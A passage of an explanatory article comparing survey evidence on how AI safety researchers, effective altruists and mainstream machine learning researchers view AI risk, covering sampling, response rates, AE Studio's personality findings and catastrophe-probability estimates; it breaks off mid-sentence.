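# How AI safety researchers' views compare with those of effective altruists and mainstream machine learning researchers

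## Who are the three groups, and which surveys have reached them?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is a very large field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted 165,226 authors on about 43,000 AI-related papers on the preprint site arXiv. Far fewer people work on AI safety, the attempt to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

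Journalists and policymakers quote members of all three groups on whether advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, how soon it might match human abilities, and how to respond. Surveys are the main evidence for what each group believes, but they differ in their respondents, dates, and questions, so the groups need to be defined carefully.

An *alignment researcher* works on making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Safety researcher* is a wider term that also includes people who study misuse, test models for dangerous abilities or work on the rules for companies and governments. Much of the field is concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects or control. The worry is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly a machine as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Surveys define AGI differently,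 so a figure about it means little without the survey's definition.

An *effective altruist* (EA) belongs to the community around the effective altruism movement. Members work on or give to causes as different as malaria, factory farming and AI risk, and many have no professional connection with AI.

Here, a *mainstream ML researcher* is an author of AI or ML papers whom a survey selected without regard to any interest in safety. The term refers only to how the person was selected, so a mainstream researcher may be very worried about AI.

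### How the groups overlap

Many safety researchers came to the subject through effective altruism, and the two communities still share forums and funders. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed both in 2024. It recruited nearly all respondents by posting on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared. A reader of AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* asked how it had handled people who belong to both groups. Counting them as effective altruists would tilt that sample towards alignment, while leaving them out would tilt it the other way, since few people fill in two surveys.

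AE Studio replied that some overlap was unavoidable. It had aimed the EA form at people who do not do technical alignment work, and the two samples reported clearly different levels of involvement in alignment. The groups are therefore probably distinct enough to compare. But because of this targeting, the AE Studio figures for effective altruists leave out most of the community's technical alignment researchers, which matters when using them to judge how highly effective altruists rate AI risk.

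The overlap between safety researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers is harder to see. Alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey worked at institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers publish at the big machine learning conferences. A survey that finds participants through papers at these conferences will therefore include some safety researchers.

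A survey of mainstream machine learning researchers is unlikely to include many AI safety researchers. The best-known survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts since 2016. In the 2023 round, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and 10.3% said the same about its effects on society (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Professional alignment researchers would presumably be among these respondents.

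The overlap is also financial. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism and a leading funder of work on existential risk, helped pay for the 2023 ESPAI and for the expert panel described below. This doesn't make the answers wrong, but O'Donovan and colleagues object to the ESPAI questions. They point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series, and they argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing their concerns. Their own survey, from University College London (UCL), uses agree-or-disagree statements, lists of options and an open question. These are the two largest surveys of mainstream researchers, and the teams behind them have quite different ideas of what such a survey is for.

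### The surveys

Both teams invited authors by email. For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues took about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading venues and found working addresses for 18,459 of them. They offered $50 for taking part, after a pilot showed that payment substantially increased responses, and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't especially attract people with strong views on AI risk. The UCL team wrote to 99,516 authors chosen at random from its much longer list and offered no payment. Its list also covered more kinds of researchers, including scientists who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI.

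Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a much smaller and more mixed group. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most of the 1,090 people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest ML conferences. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field also took part.

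The main source on effective altruists is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone engaged with the community, "however loosely", to follow an open link. The number of answers varies by topic, with roughly 1,850 for the questions about causes and 2,078 for the survey as a whole (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*).

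The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for their standing: computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The panel began in June 2025, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers its ninth wave, from May and June 2026.

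The most recent evidence on the safety field comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leading figures in existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA community, runs the summit. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. Some people in the field complain that the guest list favours those who share the organisers' outlook.

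| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents | Recruitment | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio | 2024 | Technical alignment researchers; EAs outside technical alignment work | About 125 and about 250 | Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum; $40 to charity for each respondent with a current alignment grant or, among EAs, over 5 hours a week in a cause | Unknown (open link) |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Email; $50 reward | 15% |
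| UCL, O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI-related preprints | 4,260 analysed | Email; no reward | 7.6% |
| Field | Published January 2025 | ML academics, industry staff and safety researchers | 111 | Email, personal contacts and a safety fellowship | 10% |
| EA Survey 2024, Sleegers and Moss | From December 2024 | Anyone engaged with effective altruism | 2,078 | Open link; prize draw | Unknown (open link) |
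| LEAP, Murphy and colleagues | Since June 2025 | Prominent AI, economics, industry and policy experts | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and public | Selected panel | Not comparable |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Leading figures in existential risk and AI safety | 59 published | Attendees of an invitation-only event | Not comparable |

The response rates differ more than they appear to. UCL's 7.6% corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the form. Only 5,318 finished it, or about 5% of those invited, whereas about 14% of the people with working addresses finished ESPAI. Nobody can calculate a rate for the two open links, because nobody knows how many people saw them or, in the case of effective altruism, how many people are in the community.

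A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, a problem called a selection effect. Grace and colleagues looked for one and found that most kinds of researcher had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could only compare traits such as seniority and region, because they didn't have the opinions of people who hadn't responded.

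### Which groups have answered the same questions?

AE Studio surveyed both alignment researchers and effective altruists. The two surveys had the same structure and shared many questions on personality and moral values, but most opinion questions were specific to each community. For example, effective altruists rated causes, while alignment researchers rated lines of alignment research. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how the two groups differ in temperament than of how their views on AI differ.

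Field gave safety researchers and other AI researchers the same statements about AI risk, which is the right comparison, but the safety group was small. It had ten members, most of them from one fellowship. Their average responses to these statements are all multiples of one seventh, so only seven of them seem to have answered. If so, one person moving one step on the response scale would change an average by about 0.14.

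LEAP also gives several kinds of expert the same questions, and its policy specialists include people from AI governance organisations. But it groups its experts by profession and has no separate category for safety researchers or effective altruists.

None of the seven surveys used the same questions for all three groups, so most comparisons between the groups have to combine separate surveys. For example, comparing the Summit's answers with those of ESPAI 2023 means comparing different sets of people, but also different question wordings and dates more than two years apart, with a great deal of AI progress in between.

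*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. Müller and Bostrom published a first account in 2014. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The response rate ranged from 10% among the Greek researchers to 65% among the AGI participants, who had just attended an event that Müller and Bostrom hosted.

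That unevenness affected the combined result. The AGI conference participants were a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Their median estimate for when there would be an even chance of a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2040, while the medians for the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. The combined median was also 2040, so people who quoted that year as the view of "the experts" were largely quoting the AGI conference participants.

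### Reading a median, a mean and a Likert result

Most surveys of AI risk report a median, a mean or both, and the two can differ widely. If five researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 82%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean, or average, is 24%. If the highest answer were 32% instead of 82%, the mean would fall to 14% and the median would stay at 5%.

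When people estimate the probability of disaster, many answers are often close to zero, the lowest possible value, while a few are very high, so the mean is well above the median. Both statistics are valid. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and the mean also reflects how worried the minority is. But comparing one group's median with another group's mean is a mistake, because it can produce a large gap between two groups that gave identical answers.

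A third correct way to report the same five answers is to say that 40% of the researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Readers can easily misremember this as a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Outliers skew mean dates in the same way. For the combined answers just described, Müller and Bostrom report a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Their form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, so any outlier had to be late. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never" for that question.

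A Likert scale measures how strongly people agree with a statement, usually in five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The results can be reported as the share of people who agree to any degree, or the steps can be turned into numbers and averaged. Field numbers the steps from 1 to 5, so 3 is neutral. AE Studio numbers its ratings of causes and research directions from −2 to +2, so 0 is neutral, and adds up the points.

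These averages can hide strong disagreement. If 50 of 100 people agree strongly, 45 disagree strongly and 5 are neutral, their average is 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as for a group with no strong opinions. Averaging also treats the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "somewhat" to "strongly", a convention that may not match how respondents feel. And a high score does not always mean more concern. Field's list includes both "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" and "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", so a worried researcher would normally give the first a 5 and the second a 1.

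## How do alignment researchers and effective altruists differ in the 2024 AE Studio surveys?

AE Studio asked alignment researchers and effective altruists the same questions about personality and moral values, so their answers can be compared directly. The two groups were fairly similar in temperament but less similar in age, gender balance and politics. Respondents in each group also seemed to misjudge what their own community thinks.

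### How the surveys worked

Berg (2024) announced the form for alignment researchers on LessWrong on 3 February, in *Survey for alignment researchers*. On the EA Forum, AE Studio invited any "EA-affiliated individual" to fill in a similar form. The company expected the forms to take five to fifteen minutes, although one alignment researcher reported that it took half an hour, including the optional written questions.

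Respondents first described themselves and their role in the community, then completed standard psychological scales. Finally, they rated a list of statements about alignment or effective altruism on a five-point scale. They did this twice, first giving their own view and then saying what they thought the community as a whole believed.

AE Studio published the charities that eligible respondents chose for their $40 donations. The lists include 93 people from the alignment survey (37 + 26 + 11 + 8 + 6 + 5) and 164 from the EA survey (33 + 32 + 31 + 17 for the four most popular charities, plus 51 for the other twelve). At $40 each, these 257 donations add up to $10,280, the total that AE Studio reported.

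About 74% of the alignment sample (93 of roughly 125) had a current grant for alignment work, and about 66% of the EA sample (164 of roughly 250) spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The true shares may be higher, because AE Studio stopped the donations on 9 March but left the forms open. The five-hour rule put some people off. One EA Forum reader, who had pledged part of their income to charity and volunteered a few hours a month, asked whether the survey was meant for people like them. AE Studio said yes, but added that it would not donate on their behalf.

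### Age, gender and politics

Most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 40% of the alignment researchers had been involved in their field for two years or more, compared with about 65% of the effective altruists.

Men made up 84% of the alignment sample and 60% of the EA sample. AE Studio also gives the ratios of men to women as almost 9 to 1 and about 2 to 1, presumably leaving out people who gave another answer or none. AE Studio reports that women in the alignment sample were more likely than the men to want a multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. These differences are weak evidence at most, because a ratio of 9 to 1 means that only about a dozen women answered the alignment survey.

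The gender imbalance looks real, at least among established researchers. MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, gave its own figures in a reply to AE Studio. In the winter of 2023–24, there were 12 men for every woman among its mentors, but only 4 among its trainees. Among applicants for the following summer, the ratio was 2.6 to 1, close to the EA figure, so the gap between the two communities may be closing.

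Politics is one of the clearest differences between the two groups. About 55% of alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of effective altruists. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points in samples of this size. Only four alignment researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative, so conservatism explains little of the gap. Many of the alignment researchers who identified as neither progressive nor conservative wrote in their own political label.

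### Personality and moral values

AE Studio measured personality with the widely used "Big Five" model, which covers openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions strongly). Both communities scored higher than the general population on every trait except agreeableness, on which only the effective altruists scored higher. The largest gap was in neuroticism, and AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to bad outcomes may draw people to this kind of work.

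That comparison is weak because the general-population scores came from the paper that validated the personality scales, and its sample appears to consist of people in Brazil. Among the roughly 1,500 effective altruists who answered personality questions in 2018, men scored lower on neuroticism than other men of their age. That survey used a different questionnaire and comparison group, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the 2024 figure is too weak to support a theory of why people worry about AI.

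The comparison between the two communities is sounder, because both answered the same questions. The effective altruists were more conscientious (t = 2.78, p = 0.006) and more agreeable (t = 3.07, p = 0.002). The alignment researchers were slightly more open, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The t-value is the difference between the two averages divided by an estimate of its uncertainty, and the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two populations were really the same. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the difference may still be small, because even a trivial difference has a tiny p-value in a big enough sample.

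A common measure of size is Cohen's d, the gap between the averages expressed in standard deviations. It follows from t and the sizes of the groups:

d = t × √(1/125 + 1/250)

This gives about 0.30 for conscientiousness and 0.34 for agreeableness, which most psychologists would call small to moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen effective altruist would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen alignment researcher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Agreeableness is therefore a very poor guide to which community someone belongs to.

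Even these differences may be due to chance or demographics rather than the communities themselves. AE Studio measured at least a dozen traits, and comparing more traits makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. A strict correction for twelve comparisons would lower the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to about 0.004, which the agreeableness result meets and the conscientiousness result narrowly misses. Women also tend to score higher on agreeableness, and people tend to become more conscientious as they get older, so an older group with more women would probably score higher on both traits. A t-test compares raw averages, so it can't separate the effects of age and gender from those of community.

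For moral values, AE Studio used a questionnaire with three scales:

- *Compassion* covers empathy, care for vulnerable people and fairness, including the idea of treating people according to need rather than status.
- *Liberty* covers personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to keep one's wealth.
- *Traditionalism* covers respect for authority, loyalty and social norms.

Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and their answers varied less. Both groups' liberty scores were spread widely around the middle of the scale, but AE Studio reports that the alignment researchers scored significantly higher.

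AE Studio compared the groups on these scales with the Mann–Whitney U test, which in effect pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first person scores higher. With 125 and 250 people there are 31,250 pairs, so two identical groups should give a U of about 15,600. The published values are 8,349 for compassion and 16,035 for liberty, both with a p-value close to zero. That p-value is plausible for compassion but not for liberty, because 16,035 is so close to the value expected from identical groups. Either the test included far fewer people than the full samples, or one of the published numbers is wrong. AE Studio adds in a footnote that knowing someone's community hardly helps to predict how much they value liberty.

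The liberty result is consistent in direction with the political one, since someone who dislikes government control and defends private wealth is less likely to identify as progressive. The two results may reflect much the same thing. AE Studio also trained a simple statistical model to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their psychological scores, and the liberty score was the most useful for predicting whether they supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development. That kind of model ranks the scores by usefulness but doesn't show whether people who value liberty were more or less in favour.

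The two communities were otherwise very similar. Fewer than 15% of either were strongly inclined to take risks. More than 70% of the combined sample had a very low "discount rate", meaning they would wait for a larger sum of money rather than take a smaller one sooner.

### What each community expected its members to say

The predictions surprised AE Studio most. Some questions in the table below concern *capabilities* research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and others concern *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

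| Community | Question | Respondents' own views | Their predictions for the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | Will there be AGI within five years? | Most did not expect it | The community expects it |
| Alignment researchers | Are capabilities and alignment research mutually exclusive? | Leaned clearly towards no | The community leans towards yes |
| Alignment researchers | Will there be significant alignment progress before AGI? | Fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Much less hopeful |
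| Alignment researchers | Should alignment be more multidisciplinary? | Over 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| Effective altruists | How promising is work on AI risk and other existential risks? (1 to 5) | Average of 3.84 | Average of 4.43 |
| Effective altruists | Was the movement's shift towards longtermist causes positive? | About 30% agreed, 35% disagreed | Over 40% predicted agreement |
| Effective altruists | Should longtermist causes be the movement's main focus? | About 25% agreed, 45% disagreed | Over 40% predicted agreement |
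| Both, but mainly effective altruists | Which single quality makes a person most effective? | Fewer chose high intelligence than predicted | Effective altruists overestimated its share about 2.5 times |

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) applies the 2.5 figure to alignment researchers as well as effective altruists. The original account, which is probably correct, gives the figure for effective altruists and describes the same error among alignment researchers as milder.

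Alignment researchers very accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising. Effective altruists correctly predicted that the community most values expertise in an important problem, but they overestimated how much others value learning research and coding, and underestimated how much others value communication and people skills.

Alignment researchers seem to have overestimated how pessimistic and how hostile to capabilities work their community was, and effective altruists seem to have overestimated how much theirs focused on AI risk and valued raw intelligence. Whether these findings hold depends partly on how AE Studio collected the predictions.

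### What the errors can mean

The alignment researchers who did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did are an example of what psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. AE Studio compares its findings to the "false consensus effect", but that is the opposite error, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinion.

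Pluralistic ignorance could easily arise in a community whose most visible members hold unusual views. In the optional written answers, alignment researchers described their field as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders. AE Studio had a language model summarise these answers because AE Studio had strong opinions on the questions. If most people learn what the field believes from a few prolific writers, they will attribute those writers' views to everyone. Funding may have a similar effect. AE Studio notes that the best-funded causes matched effective altruists' predictions of the community's ratings better than the actual ratings, and suggests that respondents mistook the priorities of big funders such as Open Philanthropy for those of the community.

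*Community polls on alignment controversies II* also found that people had very different ideas of where the alignment community stood, and it set out a plan to compare a panel of 15 alignment researchers with readers of the EA Forum.

However, some of the apparent errors could come from how the question was worded. AE Studio asked what the community "as a whole" believes, and people can answer that correctly without matching the spread of actual opinion. Suppose 60 members of a community of 100 disagree with a statement, 40 agree, and everyone knows this. All 100 can reasonably answer "somewhat disagree" for the community as a whole. The predictions would then show 100% disagreement, even though only 60% of members disagree.

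The intelligence result is especially open to this problem. Suppose a quarter of effective altruists named high intelligence as the most important quality, and no other quality got more votes. A well-informed person would then predict intelligence as the community's choice. If everyone did so, intelligence would appear four times as often in the predictions as in the votes. AE Studio acknowledges the general problem and suggests that a future survey could let people predict the full spread of answers.

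Results are harder to explain away when respondents predicted the opposite of their community's actual view, since informed members of a community that leans towards "no" shouldn't predict "yes". On this test, the strongest findings are the two at the top of the table, on AGI within five years and on capabilities research. The statements about capabilities were rather extreme, though. One was that nobody should do alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities, which would rule out a great deal of useful work. Most researchers unsurprisingly disagreed, but oddly, they expected their colleagues to agree. Two respondents complained that the wording was unclear, so some of the difference may be due to confusion.

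AE Studio's explanation is that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work can hardly speed them up. Alternatively, many researchers may believe that safety research requires experiments on capable models. The published answers don't support one explanation over the other.

An unusual sample may also explain the surveys' findings, mainly the result on AI risk. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole EA community, but AE Studio checked their predictions against its own sample. If that sample was unusual, the predictions could have been right. Rethink Priorities argued that in the larger samples of its EA Survey, AI risk ranked near the top, and higher still among the most involved members. AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising a cause is, not how many resources it should get. It also noted that its respondents' predictions were closer to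 the EA Survey's 2020 results than their own opinions were. AE Studio took this as support for its finding, but it is at least as consistent with an unusual sample whose members may have predicted the wider community's views well without sharing them.

The exchange had some effect. In its heading on LessWrong, AE Studio calls effective altruists' views on longtermism "lukewarm", while in the EA Forum version it describes effective altruists as "not collectively aligned" on the subject. AE Studio also said that for practical decisions it would give more weight to Rethink Priorities' results on priorities than to its own.

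### The same test among language-processing researchers

Two years before AE Studio's surveys, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) also asked a research community to predict its own opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports their NLP Community Metasurvey, run in May and June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 480 people who answered, the main analysis uses 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's leading venues in the preceding three years. Participants gave their opinions on controversial statements about the field and then estimated what percentage of respondents would agree with each.

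This design avoids two of the problems in the AE Studio surveys. Readers can compare a predicted percentage directly with the actual one, and the publication requirement makes it fairly clear whose opinions people are predicting. The prediction errors were still large. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but 17% did. They also underestimated how much their colleagues valued linguistic theory and insights from other disciplines.

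NLP researchers are a mainstream group, so misjudging one's colleagues is not limited to small communities with strong ideals. Both they and the alignment researchers underestimated their colleagues' interest in other disciplines. Both also overestimated support for a bold, much-discussed position, which was the power of scale in NLP and the imminence of AGI in alignment. An insider's account of what "everyone in the field" thinks is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, whatever the field.

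### Who answered the alignment survey?

A LessWrong commenter doubted that AE Studio had reached the people most readers think of as alignment researchers. The commenter had given up on the form because it was long and full of compulsory questions, and suspected that busy people would do the same and that many would be wary of a little-known company. In that case, the respondents would be mostly junior and loosely attached to the field, and the 18% who said they helped to lead an alignment organisation would come from small or informal ones.

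AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed about two dozen employers and programmes, including big AI companies, the Oxford institute FHI and the AI-testing organisation METR. It argued that, for busy people, a $40 donation for about 15 minutes' work amounted to $160 an hour.

This answers the stronger form of the complaint, because people with no real connection to alignment would not mostly have funding for it. But the list of employers includes any organisation with even one respondent, so it could look just as impressive if only a handful of people from the big laboratories had taken part. "Funding of some form" could mean a salary or a small grant. A sample in which most people are under 30 and most have less than two years in the field is junior by the standards of most sciences.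 It is hard to judge whether the sample is more junior than the alignment field was in early 2024, since there was no membership list to compare it with.

The donations may also have distorted the sample. One respondent told AE Studio that they had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers that was short of money, and had filled it in largely for the $40 donation. They weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations, by far the most. AE Studio replied that the camp's need for money was public knowledge, which could explain its popularity, and that only 7 of the 124 respondents had mentioned being involved with it.

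AE Studio found that its main results held when it filtered the sample in different ways. The respondent from AI Safety Camp used the company's online tool and found that people who had published a paper answered the personality questions almost the same way as people who hadn't, but their support for a pause or slowdown was about 20 points lower. So the seniority of the sample probably has little effect on the findings about temperament, but more on some opinions about AI. Anyone can check further, since *Alignment survey dashboard* contains the anonymised answers from both surveys and the code for analysing them.

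AE Studio also has a stake in how people read the results, because it specialises in what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, meaning ideas that get little attention from the rest of the field. It presents its most prominent finding, that alignment researchers doubt current work is on track, as a reason to fund those approaches. The company is open about this preference, which has no obvious bearing on the figures for age, gender or personality. But doubts about current work are equally consistent with putting more effort into existing methods, or with slowing AI down until those methods have had time to work.

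## How likely does each group think an AI catastrophe is?

The typical mainstream ML researcher sees about a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, while the typical leader in the safety field, answering a similar question, gives about 25%. The gap is too large to be random variation, but the two figures come from different questions and very different samples. Within each group, estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. There seems to be no recent figure for effective altruists as a whole.

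### What machine learning researchers answered

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about catastrophe twice. Everyone got a general question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

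Each person also got one of three questions, chosen at random, that asked more directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions named different causes or periods.

| Cause or outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
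| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction.

The median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. This looks illogical, because the general risk includes the risk of losing control and so must be at least as high. But different people answered the two questions, and rounding explains most of the gap. People tend to answer 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the sample answers 10% or more. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about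 losing control. The means differ by about three percentage points, slightly more than chance would usually produce, so naming a specific danger probably did raise the estimates a little.

The general question has the lowest mean, even though respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have lowered their estimates by reminding them of the other possibilities.

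These researchers' answers also varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers about AI advances in general and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. About 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

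The median probability that machine learning researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes from AI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though AI progressed rapidly and very publicly in that time, so more capable AI doesn't necessarily make researchers more worried. But the 5% figure is less certain than three identical results suggest. In 2019, a separate team asked nearly the same question, with five possible outcomes, of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median was 2%.

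AI Impacts ran another round of ESPAI in 2024, but the results are hard to find. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (July 2025), AlexChalk asked the EA Forum for more recent figures. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, and she still described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. The AI Impacts blog listed no such results in January 2026, and Kauk was still using the 2023 data in November 2026.

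### How far can the 5% be trusted?

Soon after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted, and he disliked having to assume that HLMI would ever exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspected the survey mostly attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. Others pointed out that AI Impacts takes money from funders linked to effective altruism.

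Some of these objections concern who answered, and Grace has good replies to them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In the worst case Grace considers, the 5% who dropped out and the 5% who skipped a question about extinction would have been the least worried of this group. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

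She also looked at respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People with a strong interest in AI risk may well have been more likely to take part, but that can't explain why the median is as high as 5%.

Grace argues that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while trying to introduce bias.

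Mitchell was partly right about seniority. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to respond. People working in industry were also underrepresented. But senior and junior researchers gave about the same estimates for extremely bad outcomes, so correcting for seniority would change those estimates little.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why, and just twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. A rough calculation shows how much damage missing opinions could do. Suppose researchers who see at least a 10% risk were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. The 41% in the hundred-year version of the question would then correspond to a true share of 26%:

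0.41 / (0.41 + 2 × 0.59) = 0.26

If researchers who see at least a 10% risk were three times as likely to respond as the others, their true share would still be 19%. A bias that strong is hard to believe, because the invitation was so vague. It would also mean that the survey overstated mainstream researchers' concern, so the true gap between them and the safety field would be wider than the measured one.

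The objections to the questions are harder to answer, and the result that best defends the sample also gives a reason to doubt the wording. The lowest option on the scale for prior thought came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." If people who have barely considered a subject give the same median as everyone else, then 5% may be less an estimate than a way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

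In an extreme example of how much question format can matter, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. When it showed them examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", their estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the other format. Grace replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, so the many ESPAI respondents who answered 10% or 50% are unlikely to have meant "practically zero". She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once. Her reply is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, in which slightly different wording would have produced a median of 2% or 10%. Surveys of ML researchers have found both figures.

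Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers tend to worry more about those than about extinction. A headline such as "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" therefore probably overstates what the typical respondent meant.

### What the safety field answers

The 59 published respondents from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine respondents (15%) put the risk at 70% or more.

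The organisers had asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", without mentioning AI. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one said that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. "Disempowerment" was also open to interpretation. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another said they wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

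An older survey shows that estimates of this size are nothing new in the field. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation in Berkeley where Bensinger himself worked. Forty-four replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons:

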